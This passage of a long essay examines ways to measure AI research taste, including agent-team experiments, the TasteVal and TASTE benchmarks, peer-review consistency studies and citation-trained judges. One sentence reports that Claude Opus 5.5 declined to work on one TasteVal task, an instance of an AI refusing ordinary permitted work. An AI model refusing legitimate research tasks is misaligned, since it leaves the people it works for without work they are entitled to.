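where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of agents working in family *i*. If nine agents work in nine different families, *H* is about 3.2 bits. If they all work on self-training, it is zero. Entropy fell quickly in the undirected team and stayed higher in the directed one. Each condition had only one team, and its members shared their findings, so the comparison is closer to one trial against one trial than to nine against nine.

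Drawing on this result, the paper argues that if taste means only choosing directions that give good final results, it is debatable whether research needs taste "or just diversity". Its example is a method that estimates how likely each label is to be correct, which sounds elegant but may do worse in practice than simply training a model on its own output.

Suppose each research direction has a 10 percent chance of solving the problem, independently of the others. One agent who picks a direction at random then has a 10 percent chance of success. If nine agents each try a different direction, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or 61 percent. If all nine pick the same direction, the chance stays close to 10 percent. If a researcher with good taste can find directions with a 20 percent chance, they need only about four attempts to reach the same 61 percent.

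In this example, good taste saves about half the compute, and a team that has the full amount can use diverse proposals in place of taste. This works because the team can use a score to pick the winner at the end. A novelist given nine varied openings for a novel would still need taste to choose one.

The assigned directions may also have reflected some taste, because the researchers supplied a list of nine plausible directions that already excluded many hopeless ones. Assigning random directions to the agents would have been a cleaner test of diversity alone.

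Observations made during the system's development, but not tested at full scale, suggest that judgement also matters after work has started. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance and the agents had to carry them out, they made much less progress. Self-training was again overrepresented in the pool, and many ideas that sounded well founded didn't work. Agents that had only a vague direction could run a quick test first and change course when it failed. Assigning agents different starting points doesn't give them the judgement to decide when to give up on an idea.

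### Separating judgement from coding

A team of agents may find a good method because it has good ideas, programs quickly and accurately, or persists. In TasteVal, released in October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn try to isolate the ideas by dividing the work between two roles. The Researcher, which is the model or person being tested, chooses an experiment, describes it in words, and reads the report to decide what to do next. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results without knowing whether the Researcher is a human or a model.

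Other models keep research decisions separate from coding. One rejects experiment descriptions that dictate code or are so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. Another rejects reports in which the Coder interprets the results or suggests a next step.

The benchmark has eight tasks, which are kept secret so that no model can train on them. In a published example of the format, the Researcher chooses 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages. A small model then trains on the selection and is scored on how well it predicts new text in all nine languages. A sensible first experiment gives every language an equal share with no filtering. After that, the Researcher has to decide whether to use the budget to remove spam, repeat the scarce Zulu and Basque texts, or do something else.

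Each run has 40 hours on one H100, a processor for AI work, and at most 120 hours of real time. The 24 human experts had relevant research experience and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the literature. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The models made six attempts per task, and all six counted towards their average, so the baseline is demanding.

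The main result is a compute multiplier, the best expert's compute divided by the model's at the same score. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mostly because a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Opus 5.5 declined to work on one task, so its result is based on the other seven. Two other models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had multipliers of 1.72 and 1.60, but their intervals included 1.

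The division of labour might have handicapped the models by hiding the code from them. To test this, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder, so there was no sign of a handicap.

The experts were still better at accounting for random variation in the scores. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated anything. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, which left it with fewer chances to abandon a bad idea early.

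Success on these tasks did not require much originality. Claude Fable 5.0 sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by how far they departed from published work. Most of the better ones combined known techniques, and some altered a technique. None of these, and none of the human submissions, contained a component new to the literature. TasteVal therefore measures how well a researcher uses the field's existing ideas within a week or so. It gives little evidence of who would have had the idea for a new field.

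### Three months or fifteen

Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that. From the same runs, Jaffe and Sherburn also report a performance multiplier, which measures how good the final result is after the full 40 hours, on a scale where a naive submission scores 0 and the best expert scores 1. It has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

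METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, distinguishes two ways to compare ability. The performance multiplier compares scores at the same amount of compute, and the compute multiplier compares the amounts of compute needed to reach the same score. Where extra compute barely raises the score, a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute.

A simple model makes this precise. Suppose every doubling of compute adds a fixed amount *b* to the score, and that one researcher's curve lies above another's by *d*. The better researcher then needs fewer doublings to reach any given score, and the compute multiplier is

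$$m=2^{d/b}$$

If *b* is 0.1, a lead of 0.1 gives a multiplier of 2 and a lead of 0.2 gives a multiplier of 4. If the expert's final score is 1, these leads correspond to final scores of 1.1 and 1.2 for the better researcher. The multiplier therefore grows exponentially as the better researcher's score rises linearly.

The published results show the two measures coming apart as models approach the human level.

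| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Best human attempt | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

From o1 to GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose fourfold and performance rose about threefold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose eightfold but performance rose only 1.6-fold. Weak models finish at scores that an expert passes in the first few hours, when progress is fast, while strong models finish at scores that the expert reaches later, when progress has slowed.

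Some of the acceleration since December 2025 could therefore come from the shape of the curves rather than a sudden improvement in judgement. Newer models also keep improving their results for longer. After 30 hours, 43 percent of Fable 5.1's runs were still improving their result, compared with 21 percent of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 often found one workable solution and then mostly adjusted its settings.

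Neither trend is the true rate at which taste improves. The compute multiplier matters to a company whose researchers are waiting for computers, because doubling it helps as much as running experiments twice as fast. Someone who wants to know whether AI will find much better methods than people do should look at the final results, where the best model leads by 14 percent.

### Predicting results without running them

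Jaffe and Sherburn also used the experiments in TasteVal to test how well models predict results. They took 1,173 finished experiments from four of the tasks and asked models to predict each experiment's score from its description and the earlier experiments and scores in the same run. This is close to the practice that Greenblatt proposed for training research taste, except that nobody trained the models for it.

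Since scores on different tasks have different units, the researchers divided each error by the typical change in score between earlier experiments in the run. If scores had typically changed by 0.02 and a prediction was off by 0.01, the error counted as 0.5. Predicting that the score would not change gave an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would have had an error of at least 0.211, because repeating the same experiment gives slightly different scores.

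The best models have covered about half the distance between those two figures. The error has been falling by about 0.05 a year, and on that trend models would cover 90 percent of the distance around October 2030. That is slow compared with a compute multiplier that doubles in three months. Models seem to have improved much faster at directing experiments than at working without them, though training on a large set of such records might change that.

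More thinking between experiments may also help. Jaffe and Sherburn made one version of Opus 5.0 keep working for up to 200,000 tokens while it waited for each result. It began writing down numerical predictions and setting conditions for stopping an experiment. It used compute 1.38 times as efficiently as the ordinary version, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.18, and cost 53 percent more. The interval is consistent with no benefit, so the result doesn't settle the objection that a model soon stops learning anything new from long deliberation.

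### Hindsight as a judge

Running every option to the end is expensive, but organisations already have records of research that went well or badly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test based on such records. The company examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended questions, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that proved unhelpful. It then gave various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked them to propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the proposal or the researcher's actual step was better.

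Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. With 129 moments, sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way, but the direction of change is plausible.

Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so a model could win simply by suggesting something else. The figure of 51 percent therefore does not mean that Opus 4.5 had matched Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic acknowledges this and presents the test as a way to compare models with each other. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

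What the two results imply for ordinary research depends on how common detours are. Suppose a fraction *q* of all decisions are detours, the rest are strong moves, and Mythos Preview wins 64 percent of the former and 20 percent of the latter. It beats the researcher more than half the time only if

$$0.64q+0.20(1-q)>0.5$$

which requires *q* to be above roughly 68 percent. Few research groups could work like that for long. The calculation is rough, because many real decisions are neither clear mistakes nor clearly strong, and because the 20 percent is a figure for the models in general.

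Another weakness is that nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge knew what the researcher's step had led to but had to predict what the alternative would have led to. The record also shows which path finally worked, so a suggestion that resembles that path will look better than an equally useful one that leads elsewhere. Knowing the outcome of the researcher's step favours the models on detours, where that step failed, and hurts them on strong moves, where it succeeded.

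A fairer version would pick moments at random, before anyone knows how they turned out, and let agents continue the session from each suggestion. Each comparison would need at least two rollouts. A single pair might mislead, but the number of rollouts needed can be estimated.

### The price of one comparison

Suppose a research group wants to know which of two directions gives the higher average score, such as a higher PGR, when agents pursue it. The following inputs are assumptions for illustration, not measurements:

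- The true difference between the two averages, Δ, is 0.1.
- Scores of independent runs in the same direction have a standard deviation, σ, of 0.3.
- One run costs $2,000, which is what each of the nine agents in Wen and colleagues' study cost on average.

The difference between two averages of *n* runs each has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). The group wants at most a 5 percent chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ. By the usual statistical rule, Δ must then be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

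$$n=2(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2=2\times 7.84\times 9\approx 142$$

The group needs 142 runs in each direction, or 284 in total, which would cost about $570,000. The cost is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as large would cost four times as much. At $282 per run, the average for Opus 5.5 in TasteVal, the same comparison would cost about $80,000.

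| Assumed difference | Runs per direction | Cost at $2,000 a run | Cost at $282 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16 | $64,000 | $9,000 |
| 0.1 | 142 | $568,000 | $80,000 |
| 0.05 | 565 | $2,260,000 | $319,000 |

Large differences between methods are cheap to detect. The best and worst of the five methods listed earlier were 0.31 apart, and confirming a gap of that size could cost less than one researcher's salary. But experts rarely argue for long about differences that large. Taste is needed to choose between proposals that look about equally good, and those are the most expensive to check.

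The real standard deviation across independent attempts is unknown, because Wen and colleagues had one team in each condition and the agents in a team read each other's findings. Sharing discoveries helps agents make faster progress but gives fewer independent measurements.

A group could do fewer runs by dropping a direction that does badly in the first twenty, as Tesauro and Galperin did with backgammon moves. It could also give both directions the same data and random settings, which would cancel some of the luck, though less than in backgammon.

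Training may be more affordable, because a value function can learn from many cheap, unreliable labels. Under the same assumptions, and if scores follow a bell curve, one run in each direction costs $4,000 and picks the better direction about 59 percent of the time. Nine runs in each cost $36,000 and pick it 76 percent of the time. For the price of one dependable verdict, a company could buy 142 single-run verdicts, each on a different pair of directions. It would take an experiment to find out which purchase trains the better forecaster, but a company could reasonably start with the 142.

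Repeating the experiments removes luck but not the mistakes that all the agents share. Wen and colleagues mention an idea that scores badly because a numerical fault spoils the training. A simple search procedure that looks only at the score might drop the whole research direction, whereas an agent that reads the logs could fix the fault and try again. The experiment measures how well a direction does when these agents pursue it, and the next generation of agents might reverse the ranking of directions.

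The verdict may also go out of date as the field changes, like the rules of thumb described in *Research is exploration*. A comparison of two training methods on this year's small models might guide decisions for only a few months. Because each comparison would cost half a million dollars, a group would want to save them for choices that commit much more money.

### Choosing the problem and the metric

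In all three studies, people had settled the largest questions before the test began. Anthropic notes that humans chose the problem and the scoring rubric for Wen and colleagues' agents. TasteVal gives the Researcher a fixed problem by design, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that problem choice may improve more slowly than the skills they measure. In the sessions with detours, a researcher had already decided that the crash was worth investigating.

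In practice, people still mostly have this role. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision, so somebody still has to write the prompt. In November 2026, METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic's progress. METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

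Anthropic argues that AI's lack of research judgement may matter less than it seems. It says most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart. It adds that if people choose the directions and agents do everything else, each person steers much more research than before. This is a good argument about the speed of progress, but the people choosing directions still have no better check on their choices, and a mistake by one of them now misdirects more agents.

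The choice of metric is partly testable. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher knew that there was a hidden score but not how it was computed. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The lower figures are also not a fair comparison with people, because the experts knew the metric when they did the tasks. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it expected in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted the real score poorly.

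Here a good metric was one that predicted the hidden score, so the benchmark could grade the choice of metric. Outside a benchmark there may be no hidden score to predict. Wen and colleagues believe the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can safely pursue. Their production trial shows how one might check an evaluation, by testing whether methods that do well on it also improve the results that matter. Anthropic had to decide which results mattered, and it used a measure of how helpful the model's replies were.

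Problem choice is harder to test because the formula for *n* needs a difference between two scores on the same scale. Agents could build the lie detector 142 times and find an average accuracy of 0.81. They could run the study of unwatched behaviour 142 times and find that the model changes its conduct in 7 percent of cases. Subtracting one figure from the other would be meaningless. A research group could score both projects by, for example, the number of harmful actions each helps to prevent in the following year. But the group would first have to agree that prevention within a year is what it wants from safety research, and a researcher who hopes to understand how models come to deceive might disagree.

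## Agreement among experts as the yardstick

A group choosing between two safety projects often cannot run them, because it lacks the money or the AI systems in question don't exist yet, and running both may not settle which is better. When it cannot run them, it usually asks people with experience. Their answers can also be used to test AI models. The testers collect experts' preferences, keep the kinds that other experts tend to share, and mark a model right when it picks the option the experts preferred. This method treats taste as an expert standard. Baig and colleagues adopted it for TASTE because they saw no ground truth for the hardest-to-verify tasks except human judgement, which is a clear guide only where people agree.

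### From 93 proposals to 92 pairs

TASTE began with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, in which fellows spend four months on a safety project. Claude Opus 4.6 read each one and worked out questions that might have prompted it. Baig and colleagues added their own, discarded the weak ones and kept 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each question. An AI grader cut these to 20, and an agent with some human guidance picked three, favouring those that resembled the human-written proposals. Baig and colleagues thought this made the proposals better but less novel.

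Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, judged the resulting 135 proposals. For each question, four of them read the three proposals and gave each an overall score from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). They also rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Each researcher's preferences could then be compared with those of the other pair, who had not been part of that discussion.

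| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Only the confident judgements made after discussion were clearly better than the 50 percent that guessing would give, so the benchmark uses only those. A pair of proposals is included if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference becomes the label. The two proposals can answer different questions, since everyone used the same scale. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Capping each proposal at ten appearances left 92 pairs built from 50 proposals.

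The estimate of how well a human expert would do used one score for each proposal, drawn from researchers who had not discussed it with the person supplying the label. The proposal with the higher score matched the label in 77 percent of 85 pairs, and another seven pairs were tied. A more conventional count, limited to 50 pairs in which one outside researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83 percent.

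The 77 percent is probably a little high, because the authors justified their filters by showing that they raised agreement in the same data. They also collected judgements on another 24 questions from only four of the researchers, with proposals generated in a slightly different way. Agreement on those questions was much lower, and the authors left them out.

### What 92 pairs can show

The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the label 60 percent of the time. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of that figure is

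$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{92}}\approx0.051$$

so the 95 percent interval runs from about 50 to 70 percent. A model that guessed would get at least 55 of the 92 pairs right, which is Fable 5's score, about 4 percent of the time. But with 19 models guessing independently, the chance that at least one would do so is about 50 percent. The evidence that Fable 5 has any of the taste in question is therefore weak. The evidence that it falls short of the researchers is better, since 77 percent lies outside its interval.

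Fable 5's score rose from 48 percent at low reasoning effort to 60 percent at maximum effort, a gain of 11 correct answers. If this rise is real, extra computing can improve a judgement even when nobody runs an experiment. Fable 5 judged the same pairs both times, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many answers changed, and the margin of about 14 points either way that would apply to independent samples does not apply here. The rise would be just significant at the 5 percent level if 18 answers changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong, but not if 26 improved and 15 got worse.

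Fable 5 also improved with effort when it scored proposals one at a time, from 46 to 58 percent. This is some support, but it comes from the same proposals and labels, and no other model improved in both formats. Repetition adds further uncertainty. Four proposals appear ten times each, so a model whose verdict on one of them happens to match the researchers' gains several points at once. Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 62 percent when prompted for its own judgement instead of a prediction of the researcher's. Baig and colleagues trace this surprising result largely to the most repeated proposals.

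### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect judge would miss some labels, because the people who supplied them make mistakes. Suppose one proposal in every pair really is better, and each of two experts identifies it with probability *p*, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree})=p^2+(1-p)^2$$

With *p* at 0.77, the agreement rate is 0.593 + 0.053, or about 65 percent. Two experts can therefore each be right more than three-quarters of the time and still disagree on about a third of the pairs.

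In TASTE, however, 77 percent is a rate of agreement between outside researchers and the label, and the label is one researcher's opinion. If the label is right with probability *q* and the outside judgement with probability *r*, then

$$0.77=qr+(1-q)(1-r)$$

If the labels and the outside judgements are equally reliable, *q* and *r* are both about 0.87. The noise ceiling, which is the score of a model that always picked the better proposal, would then be 87 percent. If the labels were perfect, the ceiling would be 100 percent and the outside judgements would be right 77 percent of the time. The labels come from confident researchers and the outside scores from researchers of any confidence, so the ceiling is probably between 87 and 100 percent. The best model is then further below the ceiling than the gap between 60 and 77 percent suggests.

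The formula also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose experts are always right on half the pairs and right only 54 percent of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is still 77 percent, but two of them agree on 75 percent of pairs instead of 65. High agreement may therefore show only that a benchmark contains many easy pairs.

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) applied the method to graphic design in an unrelated benchmark also called *TASTE*. Two groups of five professional designers compared the output of four image generators on criteria such as typography and colour harmony. The five designers in a group split three to two on 47 percent of pairs and were unanimous on only 17 percent. These shares imply that two designers agree about 58 percent of the time. By a related measure, they agree about as much as people do about films.

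Zhu and colleagues put the ceiling for a model at 74 percent, the average share of designers who sided with their group's majority. But each designer's own vote counts toward that majority, so five people tossing coins would average 69 percent on the same measure. The best of nine existing AI judges matched the majority 54 percent of the time, and a small network trained on the designers' choices reached 61 percent.

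### Two committees for the same papers

Scientific conferences offer a larger test of whether experts agree. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In 2021 they differed on 203 of 882, or 23 percent (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted.

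The 2021 committees thus agreed on 77 percent of papers, the same figure as in TASTE, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Each committee accepted only about 23 percent of papers, so two committees deciding at random would have agreed 65 percent of the time. The actual committees' agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. For TASTE's researchers it was about half of the way, but they judged only pairs that the filters had selected, whereas the committees judged every paper.

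Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of the disagreement came from personal opinion. They split the score that reviewer *j* gave paper *i* into three parts:

$$y_{i,j}=f_i+b_j+\varepsilon_{i,j}$$

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, *b<sub>j</sub>* is the reviewer's general strictness or leniency, and *ε<sub>i,j</sub>* is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The variances of the three were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for strictness, about half of the variation in scores was opinion that the other reviewers did not share. Averaging over more reviewers would reduce that half, but not any prejudice they all share, which is included in *f<sub>i</sub>*.

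The committees agreed least about the best work. In 2021 one of them picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, with three in common. After the decisions, the organisers showed the chairs of disputed papers what the other committee had written. Of the chairs who replied, 48 percent called the paper borderline, 45 percent stood by their own committee's decision and 7 percent thought the other committee was right.

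Conference reviews at least provide a larger sample. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, another machine learning conference, and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores, so the margin of error is about three points instead of ten. But the labels reflect the reviewers' disagreements, and the reviewers had read finished papers, while the model must judge a proposal.

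### Whether discussion helps

People who discuss a question may end up agreeing because one has corrected another's mistake, or because one has given way. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 experienced reviewers into four panels and had each panel score the same pool of grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Discussion brought the members of each panel closer together but moved the panels further apart. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them. A single panel's verdicts would therefore have looked reliable to anyone who had not seen the other panels' scores.

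The same pattern appeared in a milder form at NeurIPS. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards, so discussion barely brought the committees closer. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

Reviewers do not seem to follow whoever speaks first, at least at conferences. In *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) varied whether the most positive or the most negative reviewer was asked to open the discussion of 1,544 papers, and found no sign that this changed the outcome. In some review systems, reviewers also agree closely from the start. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports close agreement among reviewers of European research grants both before and after they met, and suggests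 that the generally high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason.

TASTE guards against the most obvious form of this problem by measuring agreement between researchers from different pairs, so one partner giving way to the other cannot directly raise the figures. Averaging a confident researcher's first score with the partner's did not improve agreement, which was 57 percent, compared with 68 percent after a real discussion. This suggests that the conversations added information.

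The evidence is weak, though. Among confident judgements, agreement rose from 59 to 68 percent after discussion, but with 70 comparisons before and 58 after, the margin of error on that difference is about 17 points. Across all judgements, agreement fell slightly. Discussion may have made researchers better at knowing when to be confident without making their preferences more alike.

### What the filters remove

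The two-point rule excludes close calls, which are the cases where people most need taste. If a researcher gave both the lie detector and the test of unwatched behaviour a 4, that pair could not enter the benchmark on that researcher's scores. Of the 50 proposals that did enter, half scored 1 or 2 and only eight scored 4 or 5, so TASTE mainly tests whether a model can tell a weak idea from a decent one. Cortes and Lawrence concluded from papers' later citations that NeurIPS reviewers, too, were better at spotting poor papers than at picking out the best.

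Because of the confidence rule, only six of the ten researchers supplied any labels, and one supplied 38 of the 92. The standard instructions tell the model to predict the preferences of the particular researcher behind each label, so about two-fifths of the benchmark comes close to asking what one person likes. Outside researchers mostly shared those preferences, so the labels still count as something like an expert standard. But on 16 pairs, most of the outside judgements went against the label.

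The discussions themselves show what kinds of disagreement the filters deal with. Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 sort 129 recorded disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would work or how future AI will behave | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% |
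| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | about 19% |

Experts sometimes disagree because one of them has misread something or lacks some knowledge, and a conversation can often fix such errors. If they expect different results, agents could test some of those forecasts by running the experiments, but no experiment can settle a disagreement over how much weight to give each criterion. Leaving out pairs that experts disagree on for this last reason makes a benchmark more reliable, but a high score is then no evidence of how a model would handle them.

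Models and researchers may also disagree partly because they weigh the same qualities differently. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable or more novel. Fable 5's judgments of importance correlated strongly with its own preferences (0.75) but only weakly with the researchers' choices (0.23). Its judgments of novelty correlated less with its own preferences (0.12) than with the researchers' choices (0.36). Fable 5 could apparently identify some of the novelty that the researchers rewarded, but gave it little weight.

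Another part of the gap looks like a mistake by the models. The researchers and the models were both instructed to judge the ideas, not how well each one answered the question, but the models often judged how well it answered the question. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 scored 31 percent with the question visible and 47 percent with it hidden. On the other 74 pairs, it scored 69 percent with the questions visible.

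### A model that knows better

Cortes and Lawrence warn that "Consistency does not imply correctness". If both committees accepted papers by their number of references, they would agree perfectly but still make bad choices. The commentators who approved Sylvester's backgammon move were also wrong, even though they agreed with one another.

Agreement with experts cannot show that a model has overtaken them. If the experts' labels are right 87 percent of the time, a model with perfect judgement scores only 87 percent. A model that scores 95 percent must have learned to reproduce some of the experts' errors. Agreement is therefore most useful while models are clearly worse than the experts, as Baig and colleagues say they are.

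The paper presents the benchmark as a proxy for one part of research judgement and doesn't claim that the researchers who rated the proposals are always right. A model that predicted experienced researchers' opinions well could stand in for their feedback and save them time, even if its judgement were never better than theirs. The paper also acknowledges that its ten researchers may not represent the field and sometimes rated proposals outside their specialities. It recommends that future studies give raters proposals from their own narrow areas.

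### Ten minutes for each proposal

In the online discussion of the benchmark, one reader objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent 90 minutes reading and 60 minutes discussing each batch of 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. Each proposed project would take two people four months. By contrast, the experts in TasteVal read for at least four hours before starting any task. The models had no web search and wrote few tokens. With more time, the researchers might have agreed more often or found better reasons to disagree.

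Another reader thought the comparison with humans was unfair because the researchers could discuss their judgements and the models could not. The researchers themselves had been close to chance before they talked. One of the benchmark's authors accepted both points and narrowed the conclusion to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their judgements. The author still preferred giving models more reasoning effort to staging a conversation between them, expecting a capable model to use the extra thinking more efficiently than a simple debate script would. The reader asked whether debate among several agents might be the main thing missing.

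The same author said it is uncertain how far taste learned on questions with measurable results will carry over to questions without them, and hopes that benchmarks like TASTE will reduce the uncertainty. In a discouraging first comparison, Claude Opus 5 used compute about as efficiently as the best human experts in TasteVal, where every experiment returned a score, but matched the researchers' preferences in TASTE only 51 percent of the time. There could still be some carry-over, since the 51 percent figure has a margin of error of ten points and TASTE gives a good deal of weight to one person's opinions.

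## Citations, popularity and other later verdicts

A tester who doubts today's experts can look up how past choices turned out, such as which papers gathered hundreds of citations or which headlines readers clicked on. A model can train on thousands of such cases because the outcomes are already recorded. This approach treats taste as the ability to predict how other people will receive something.

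### Training a judge on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, applied the idea to research. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations. They call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback.

Old papers have had more time to collect citations than new ones, and papers in large fields have more possible readers. Tong and colleagues therefore paired papers from the same narrow subject category and about the same date. A pair entered the training set if the two citation counts were far enough apart:

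$$c_{\text{hi}}-c_{\text{lo}}\ge 8\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{c_{\text{hi}}-c_{\text{lo}}}{c_{\text{hi}}}\ge 0.3$$

A pair of papers with 30 and 20 citations qualifies, but a pair with 100 and 80 does not, because the relative gap is too small. The 720,341 pairs come from 2.1 million papers on the preprint server arXiv, and 83 percent of the pairs are in physics.

The judge is a language model that reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, reasons in writing and names the paper it expects to have more citations. It makes several attempts at each pair. An attempt earns a reward *r* of 1 if it names the right paper and 0 otherwise, and training compares it with the other attempts at the same pair:

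$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

If six of eight attempts are right, each of the six gets +0.58 and each of the other two gets −1.73. Training then proceeds as it does in mathematics, with attempts marked right or wrong against the citation record.

The main test, SciJudgeBench, has 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training set. The citation counts in each pair differ by at least 32 and by at least 50 percent. The judge compares each pair twice, once in each order, and must be right both times. Random guessing would score 25 percent, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. The table gives results for the larger of the two main judges, which has 30 billion parameters.

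| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores at ICLR | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6 percent on the main test without special training, which is too close to 82.7 percent to separate the two. The result for 2025 is more impressive, because the judge had trained only on earlier papers. But Tong and colleagues counted those citations in July 2026, when the papers had been out for 7 to 19 months, so the test is weak evidence of long-term impact.

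The peer-review test is easier than it looks because it pairs papers from the top tenth of each year's ratings with papers from the bottom tenth. The typical gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The biology test has only 160 pairs, so the improvement there amounts to nine more correct answers.

Some of the skill carried over between fields. When Tong and colleagues trained the same model only on computer science, its accuracy on physics rose from 64.4 to 70.9 percent. Training on all fields raised it to 81.2 percent. So training without any physics produced roughly two-fifths of the improvement in physics, and the rest seems to depend on learning what physicists cite.

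### Closer calls and hidden results

*TastyBench* used citations on a much harder set of papers. It began with 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations, and kept the 38 that proposed better algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. It ranked them by citation velocity, the slope of a line through each paper's citations over its first 15 months. A language model reduced each abstract to a paragraph that described the approach without the results. A judge model then chose between two approaches at a time, and *TastyBench* compared the resulting ranking with the one based on citation velocity.

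Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did badly. Telling them that only citation velocity mattered did not help, and giving them longer summaries of 25 of the papers did not help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when it read whole introductions and methods sections, but those often discuss results. With 38 papers, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.3. Nobody tested how well people would do.

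The models had no training for the task and had to choose among similar papers that were all fairly successful. They also could not see the results, and that difference matters more for research taste. An abstract usually reports what the researchers found, so Tong and colleagues partly measured the ability to recognise an important result. A group choosing between the lie detector and the test of unwatched behaviour has no results to read. Both studies also leave out failed projects, as published records usually do.

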